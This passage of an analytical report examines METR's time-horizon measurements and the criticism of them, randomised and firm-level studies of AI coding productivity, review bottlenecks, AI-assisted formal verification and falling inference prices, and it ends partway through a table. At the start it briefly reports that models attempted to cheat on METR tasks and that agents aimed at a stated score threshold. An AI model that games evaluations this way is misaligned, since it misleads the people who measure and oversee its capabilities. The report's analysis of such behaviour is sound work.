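Because few of the tasks are long, a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50%. Counting the cheating attempts as failures makes the curve fall steeply among the long tasks, while counting them as successes keeps it nearly flat, so that it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. Neither rule is quite fair, since a model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

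It can also be hard to say what counts as cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, and Metavert mentions agents that lost marks for aiming at a score threshold stated in the task.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but because METR relied partly on the trend to judge the model, the model can't also be evidence for the trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

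### Longer tasks and judgment

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The measurements include tasks far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The new tasks partly address the shortage of hard ones, but most of their human times are estimates, so the "working week" figure is partly a judgment.

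Agents can complete some even longer tasks. In April 2026, METR announced early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents finished programming jobs that would take people weeks. In one, an agent wrote its own version of a 16,000-line program. But a few successes don't establish a horizon of several weeks, because a horizon is a prediction across many tasks and rebuilding an existing program is an unusually clear goal.

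Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few open-ended tasks, so it cannot say how fast models are improving at them.

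### What the hours mean in real work

A common objection is that succeeding half the time is not good enough. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% horizon doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. The horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate, and Naam puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a quarter of the 50% figure. Marcus also disputes that Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's tasks to measure, since it still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

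METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 29 seconds, but that number depends heavily on the exact shape assumed for the curve.

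The 50% horizon is most useful where tests easily catch bad attempts and the agent can try again, although retrying won't help with tasks it fails every time. If someone has to find the fault by reading the code, the 80% horizon is a better guide, but it may still overstate how long a task the agent can reliably finish.

Nathan Witkin raises a more serious objection in *Against the METR graph*, where he calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic. He draws on differences from real work that METR had listed in its own paper. A program can score every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. None of the tasks involves working with others, and very few penalise a mistake along the way. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

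Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models' horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI reports a 46% success rate on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks. If success falls with length on real work as it does on METR's tasks, that implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tests. Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

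Those ratios are rough. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and he compares them with horizons inferred from the index, not with METR's own tests. The work is also AI research, which may be harder than ordinary programming. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. Some independent evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

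Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the trend overstates how fast models are getting better at real work, as well as how good they already are. Four months of data from one company is not enough to tell whether it will continue. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, but most of those tasks also had clear answers.

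The time estimates also depend on who does the tasks. METR's testers start each task with no knowledge of the project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. A maintainer who knows the code could be up to ten times faster, according to Naam. At that speed, a task at Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon might take the maintainer little more than an hour. Witkin objects that METR relied on a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of them from leading universities, but that doesn't address the small sample size.

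In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect the results. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if many people gave up. Taking the failures into account lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

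If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. An error affects the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. That could have happened if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

### Will the pace last until 2030?

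Another weakness of the doubling time is that it assumes each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

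This makes some past progress less impressive. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40, so most of the gain between them fell in the easy range. But this doesn't seem to fully explain the faster trend since 2023, because growth doesn't appear to have slowed once models passed 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. Given the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the true doubling time could be anywhere from two months to just over five.

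Whether this pace can last depends on its causes. One is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. If the speed-up came from devoting a growing share of computing power to this training, the speed-up should fade when that share can't grow much further.

Another possible cause is AI's contribution to AI research, which could sustain or increase the pace. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, not in time horizons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no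 sign of a major bottleneck ahead. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic had it redacted. Naam summarises a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who argue that higher spending and other inputs account for much of the speed-up. If they are right, progress would slow when spending slows.

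METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. But a good fit to past data is weak evidence of how long the trend will continue, and small differences in the doubling time soon produce large differences in the projected horizon. The table projects Claude Opus 4.6's horizon four years ahead, to February 2030, at METR's two best-known rates. It uses the central estimate and both ends of the confidence interval, and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

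| Horizon in February 2026 | February 2030, doubling every 196 days | February 2030, doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | about 5 months of work | 6 years |
| 12 hours | 1 year | 14 years |
| 66 hours | 6 years | 75 years |

Switching between the slower and faster rates changes the projection for 2030 by a factor of thirteen, about as much as the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's starting horizon does. The faster rate is also uncertain. The confidence interval for its doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a 2030 horizon of anywhere from 3 to 77 years of work from a 12-hour start. GPT-6 Astra's result of about a working week, or 40 hours, favours the faster rate so far. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon should have reached about 25 hours by September at the slower rate and 37 at the faster one. However, this comparison mixes two sets of tasks, and both the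 starting and finishing figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The larger numbers in the table would also be very hard to test. METR's method requires a single task that nobody can simply split into independent parts, and METR would have to find people to time on it or trust an estimate. Projects that need 14 years of work usually go to teams, whose members divide up the job and spend part of their time coordinating, and METR's current tasks leave out that coordination.

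## Do developers and firms produce more software with these models?

Developers who adopt AI tools produce a good deal more code, but their output of finished software grows much less. In a study of 718 firms, developers opened 23% more pull requests after their employers adopted coding agents, but the number of completed work items did not clearly increase. Code review accounts for part of the difference, because people still do much of it and AI has given them more code to review.

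### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 issues they wanted to work on in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For nearly every issue, METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

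Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they needed about 71 minutes and thought they had needed 48. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

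METR defined each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI, then measured the time to finish it, including changes that reviewers asked for. Many other studies count lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers overrated AI's usefulness, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were also large, at 1.1 million lines on average, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of how they worked. Finally, the AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it.

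The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that he suspected AI coding tools have a steep learning curve. More than half of the paper's participants had never used Cursor, and the only one with over 50 hours' experience of it got faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among people who had no more experience with their tools than these participants had. He added that heavy users of AI may become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

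Results from sixteen developers using early 2025 models on code they knew well can't show how much today's models help. But the gap between measured and estimated time is still a reason to distrust surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February.

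| | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving was larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI chose not to take part. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of developers refused to. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

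Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Many therefore held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI shortens half of them by 10% and the other half by 50%. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves 10%, the trial will measure 10%.

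Other problems affected the timings. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task took.

The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. If half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving, so 20% is not a best guess.

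METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much. In its progress report from the same period, METR wrote more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration". That claim depends on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias, because the raw figures alone don't establish it.

METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and returning to fixed tasks that it sets itself. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. The studies of 2026 tools described below use records of ordinary work, which avoids the refusals but gives up random assignment.

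### Would maintainers accept the code?

Finishing a task sooner helps a project only if its maintainers can use the result. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

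The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

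Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on quality, and GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models on it.

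These were first attempts, though, and human contributors can normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, so the rejection rate of one half should not be applied to current models. Even so, many of Claude Opus 5's working solutions on Senior SWE-Bench still fell short on quality in July 2026.

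### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

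Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences ("staggered" because developers started using AI at different times). They took the change in each developer's output after starting and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If new users went from 20 pull requests to 26 while the others went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be four pull requests.

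Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so some may have changed other working habits at the same time.

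Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and roughly doubled after nine months. This delay could help explain why short studies find smaller effects. But the models also improved over those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of developers' growing experience with AI.

The evidence mostly suggests that developers did not inflate the count, although a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers were splitting up their work. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, large projects.

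The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, as He and colleagues point out. Its engineers also produced more than its reviewers could easily handle. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size.

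### From lines of code to released software

A merged pull request is only a step towards software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimated the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

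| Monthly or weekly activity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in ways the data didn't capture. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make its effect look too large. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Any remaining bias would affect the absolute numbers more than the steep fall from one row to the next.

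The number of new apps has also risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly in the Google Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps during their first three months has not increased on any of the four platforms. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

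Demirer and colleagues explain the fall from code to releases with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two. At zero, people and AI would have to work in fixed proportions, so extra code would be useless without extra human effort. If the two matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

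where A is the amount of AI output, H is human effort and both start at 1. With the same human effort, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and so does making it unlimited.

### Coding agents at 718 firms

Most software that companies write for themselves never appears in an app store, and much of it is in private repositories. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this kind of work with data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The data cover 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They include code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project-management program Jira, calendar meetings, staff records and the use of AI tools.

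Chen and Stratton used the same type of method as He and colleagues, but compared firms instead of individual developers. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. If those delays are unrelated to how fast a firm would have grown anyway, firms that had not yet adopted AI show what would have happened to earlier adopters without it.

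| Effect on the firm | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed Jira issues and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

A Jira issue counts as complete once its code is in use, so a completed issue is closer to finished software than a pull request is. The data rule out agents raising output by more than 12%, so output grew at most about half as much as the central estimate for pull requests. AI might have led firms to put more work into each issue, which a simple count would miss. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

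When developers used agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review limited output. He et al. also found longer reviews and more comments on AI-written changes, but no extra rounds of revision. Reviewers at the company they studied may have discussed these changes more without finding more to correct.

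Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version based on 500 firms, suggests other reasons why faster coding did not produce more features. Developers may spend the time they save on tests or old bugs, and cautious firms may use AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. This work would be valuable but would not show up in a count of features. Jellyfish benefits commercially if firms believe they need to find their bottlenecks, but it reviewed the August paper only for confidential information.

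Chen and Stratton find no significant change in employment. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff and more than 13.8% in its engineering staff, so they could have missed a loss of one engineer in eight. Their method also can't detect changes that affect all firms alike. If employers everywhere hired fewer programmers because they expected AI to improve, staffing would change equally at firms with and without agents, and the estimated effect would be zero.

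The same design probably understates the effect of AI on the people who use it most. A firm counts as an adopter even if many of its developers never open the tool. If half of them used an agent and their pull requests rose by 46%, the firm's average would rise by 23%. Agents were also fairly new when the data ended in March 2026. If gains take nine months to build up, as they did at the company with the doubling target, many firms had not yet reached the full effect by then. The study is therefore good evidence that software output did not rise as much as code output in the short run, but weak evidence about the eventual effect of the models of late 2026.

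### Why faster coding speeds up the whole job so little

A blog post about Demirer and colleagues' paper, also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), explains their result with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast. That share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speed-up of the whole job is the old time divided by the new time:

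speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Writing and testing code takes up roughly 25% to 35% of software development, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). If the share is 30% and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.37 times. Making that part a hundred times as fast raises the speed-up to 1.42, and instant coding would raise it only to 1.43. If AI instead made 60% of the job ten times as fast, the speed-up would be 2.17, so speeding up other parts of the job helps more than making coding faster still.

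The value of f, the share of working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, is uncertain and differs between jobs. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classed 54% of engineers' tasks as mainly coding that requires little knowledge of the company. If these tasks also took 54% of the time, doing them ten times as fast would make engineers' work 1.95 times as fast overall.

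The formula also assumes that people use the time saved on coding for the remaining steps. But when firms adopted AI assistants, the share of engineers' work made up of coding tasks rose by one percentage point. Firms seem to have responded to faster coding by assigning more of it, which adds to the code waiting for review.

In the invented example below, writing and testing take 30% of the time, review takes 20% and everything else takes 50%.

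| What AI changes | New time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing are ten times as fast | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| The same, but review takes 50% longer | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| The same, but review takes twice as long | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Writing, testing and review are all ten times as fast | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| Nine tenths of the whole job is ten times as fast | 0.19 | 5.26 |

If review took 2.35 times as long, it would cancel the entire gain from faster coding. Time spent waiting in a queue can be enough to cause a delay that large. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and changes arrive at random. In the standard queueing model, the average change takes 1/(10 − a) days to wait for and complete review, where a is the average number arriving each day. This takes half a day if eight changes arrive each day, and two days if 9.5 arrive.

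*Queue & AI* (2026) points out that errors the reviewers miss add to the queue, because they come back later as new work. If one change in ten comes back, 9.5 new changes a day become about 10.6. That is more than the team can handle, so the queue keeps growing and the faster coding slows the whole process down.

### When AI also reviews and tests

The obvious remedy is to let AI do the reviewing. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment held steady at about half.

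He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone still understands the code. Demirer and colleagues nevertheless expect better models to ease the human bottlenecks, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

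Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a particular property, could replace some of the reading of code. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A language model can safely make mistakes in a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, and the model can try again. The obstacle has been the amount of labor required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

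In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned these tests into exact specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

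Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, repaired them and proved the repaired versions safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A tester would be unlikely to try that combination, but a proof covers every input within its limits.

Anthropic stresses that the guarantees are narrow. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. They also cover only the property in the specification. Microsoft's Base64 decoder wrongly reported that its result would not fit, and a proof that the decoder never crashes would not have revealed this fault. To catch it, somebody would have had to specify how the decoder should treat spaces when it checks the available memory. A proof against that specification would also have caught the variants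 that the coding agent's repair missed.

Proofs could therefore replace the part of review that checks for crashes and memory errors. People would still have to decide whether a change is worth having, whether it fits the design and whether the specification describes what users need. If proofs removed half of the review time in the example above, the speed-up would rise from 1.37 to 1.59. Reaching 5.26 would also require AI to do most of the planning, discussion and coordination.

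### AI's share of the code

AI companies often cite the share of their own code that AI writes as a sign of progress. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told journalists that Claude Code wrote "something like over 70 per cent" of proposed changes to the company's code, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025). That same month, participants in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI than without it. Both can be true, because the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves.

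AI can also write a high share of the code without a large increase in output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost none of the pull requests at first and about 90% by April 2026. Output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month per developer, but people wrote only about four of those 44 themselves. If they had kept writing 21 while AI wrote the other 90%, the total would have been over 200. AI mostly replaced code that people would have written, so output doubled instead of growing tenfold.

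The result also depends on which developers are counted. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4%. That figure covers one tool across a site with millions of users, many of whom had not adopted it, so the share inside the company that makes Claude Code could still be very high.

These percentages are useful for tracking adoption and for roughly estimating how much code now reaches reviewers without a person having written it. Measuring productivity would also require a company to publish how much software it finished and how many hours its staff worked, before and after it adopted AI.

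## How fast does the price of a given level of coding ability fall?

Most studies that track the cheapest model able to reach a fixed benchmark score find that the price of reaching that score falls at least fivefold a year. A September 2026 estimate for mathematics, science and games is 13-fold a year. Average prices across all models on sale fall much more slowly, by about 40% a year in one recent index. There is little evidence on coding alone, but the cost of a good score on SWE-bench Verified fell unusually fast between late 2025 and mid-2026.

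### From a score to a price trend

To measure price at constant capability, an analyst fixes a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a curve to those prices. For example, Vals AI's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified lists the average cost of an attempt next to each model's score. The table uses a fixed score of 75%, which was close to the best on that leaderboard in November 2025.

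| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 75% | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | $0.77 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | $0.28 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 |
| End of July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | $0.01 |

The leaderboard gives no release dates for most models, so others may have been cheapest for part of the gap between December and July.

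A price that falls by the same percentage every month forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so analysts fit a line to the logarithms of the prices. For these four models, the fitted price falls by about 34% a month, or 150-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices gives about 460-fold a year. Vals AI rounds costs to the nearest cent, so the last price could be anywhere from half a cent to one and a half cents. This rounding alone could put the fitted rate anywhere from about 100-fold to 260-fold a year.

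The choice of score affects the measured rate even more. GPT-5 scored 69% in August 2025 at $0.27 per task. The price of a 69% score fell about 27-fold over the following year, a small fraction of the rate at 75%. Models first reached 75% in November 2025, and the first to do so were expensive.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks and found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. One of the six, HumanEval, tests coding by asking for short Python functions. GPT-4 scored 67% on it in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By July 2024, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B matched that score for $0.10. The line Epoch AI fitted to prices over that period falls about 36-fold a year. For a score of 71%, the fitted line falls only about ninefold a year, because the first model in the data to reach that score, GPT-3.5 Turbo,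 cost just $3.25.

The 900-fold annual figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. The price of reaching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 between May and December 2024, or 62-fold in seven months. The annual figure is an extrapolation of that pace to a full year.

Epoch AI compared prices per token, which makes newer models look cheaper than they are if they write long chains of reasoning. Jean-Stanislas Denain's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges this weakness and adds that the estimate is probably unusually vulnerable to test questions appearing in training data and to companies tuning their models for the tests.

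Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by working out what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then fitted this equation:

log(price) = a + b × log(odds of success) + c × time

The equation includes the odds of success, so c measures how prices change over time among models with equal scores. The price falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year, which came to 5.3 for GPQA Diamond and 11.7 for AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition.

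For SWE-bench Verified, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 4.7-fold a year, but they have only 13 data points. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 32, so the data are compatible with anything from a price rise of almost half each year to a 32-fold fall. This is the most direct published estimate for repairing real software, but it is too imprecise to show that prices fall at a different rate for coding than for other subjects.

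Two smaller coding benchmarks suggest faster declines. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a 64-fold drop per year. Different ways of fitting the same data give annual drops from 33-fold to almost 150-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the central estimate is that the cost halved every six weeks, but this is based on only about a year of data.

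Epoch AI's later work, which counts the tokens each model uses, provides the broadest recent estimate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The full analysis, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks since 2023, none of which tests coding. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games, so the rate of decline varies somewhat by subject.

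Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. It falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches the score, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. This slowdown could explain much of the spread in Epoch AI's earlier figures, and it fits the difference between the 69% and 75% scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why two recent studies find much slower declines

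In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. The data include 21,024 monthly list prices for text and code models. Zhu combined 64 benchmarks into a single measure of ability and estimated how the price of the same ability changed across all the listed models, rather than tracking only the cheapest model at one score. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025, mostly in months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market.

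A conventional index would have missed most of this decline because it follows each model's own price from month to month. Measured that way, prices fall only 7% a year, since companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead offer a better one at a similar price. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* ("Moore's Law falls short") gives an example from late 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic considers it as good as the larger Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

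In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) studied 62 token prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. For flagship models the fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3% of the variation in price. These rates do not track the price of a fixed level of ability, because the economy models of 2026 are far better than those of 2023. Du also defines the tiers by price. A flagship model is one that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so the flagship price can never fall below $5, however cheap the same ability becomes.

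The table converts the estimates to a common unit, the price after one year of something that cost $100.

| Estimate | What it compares | Price a year later |
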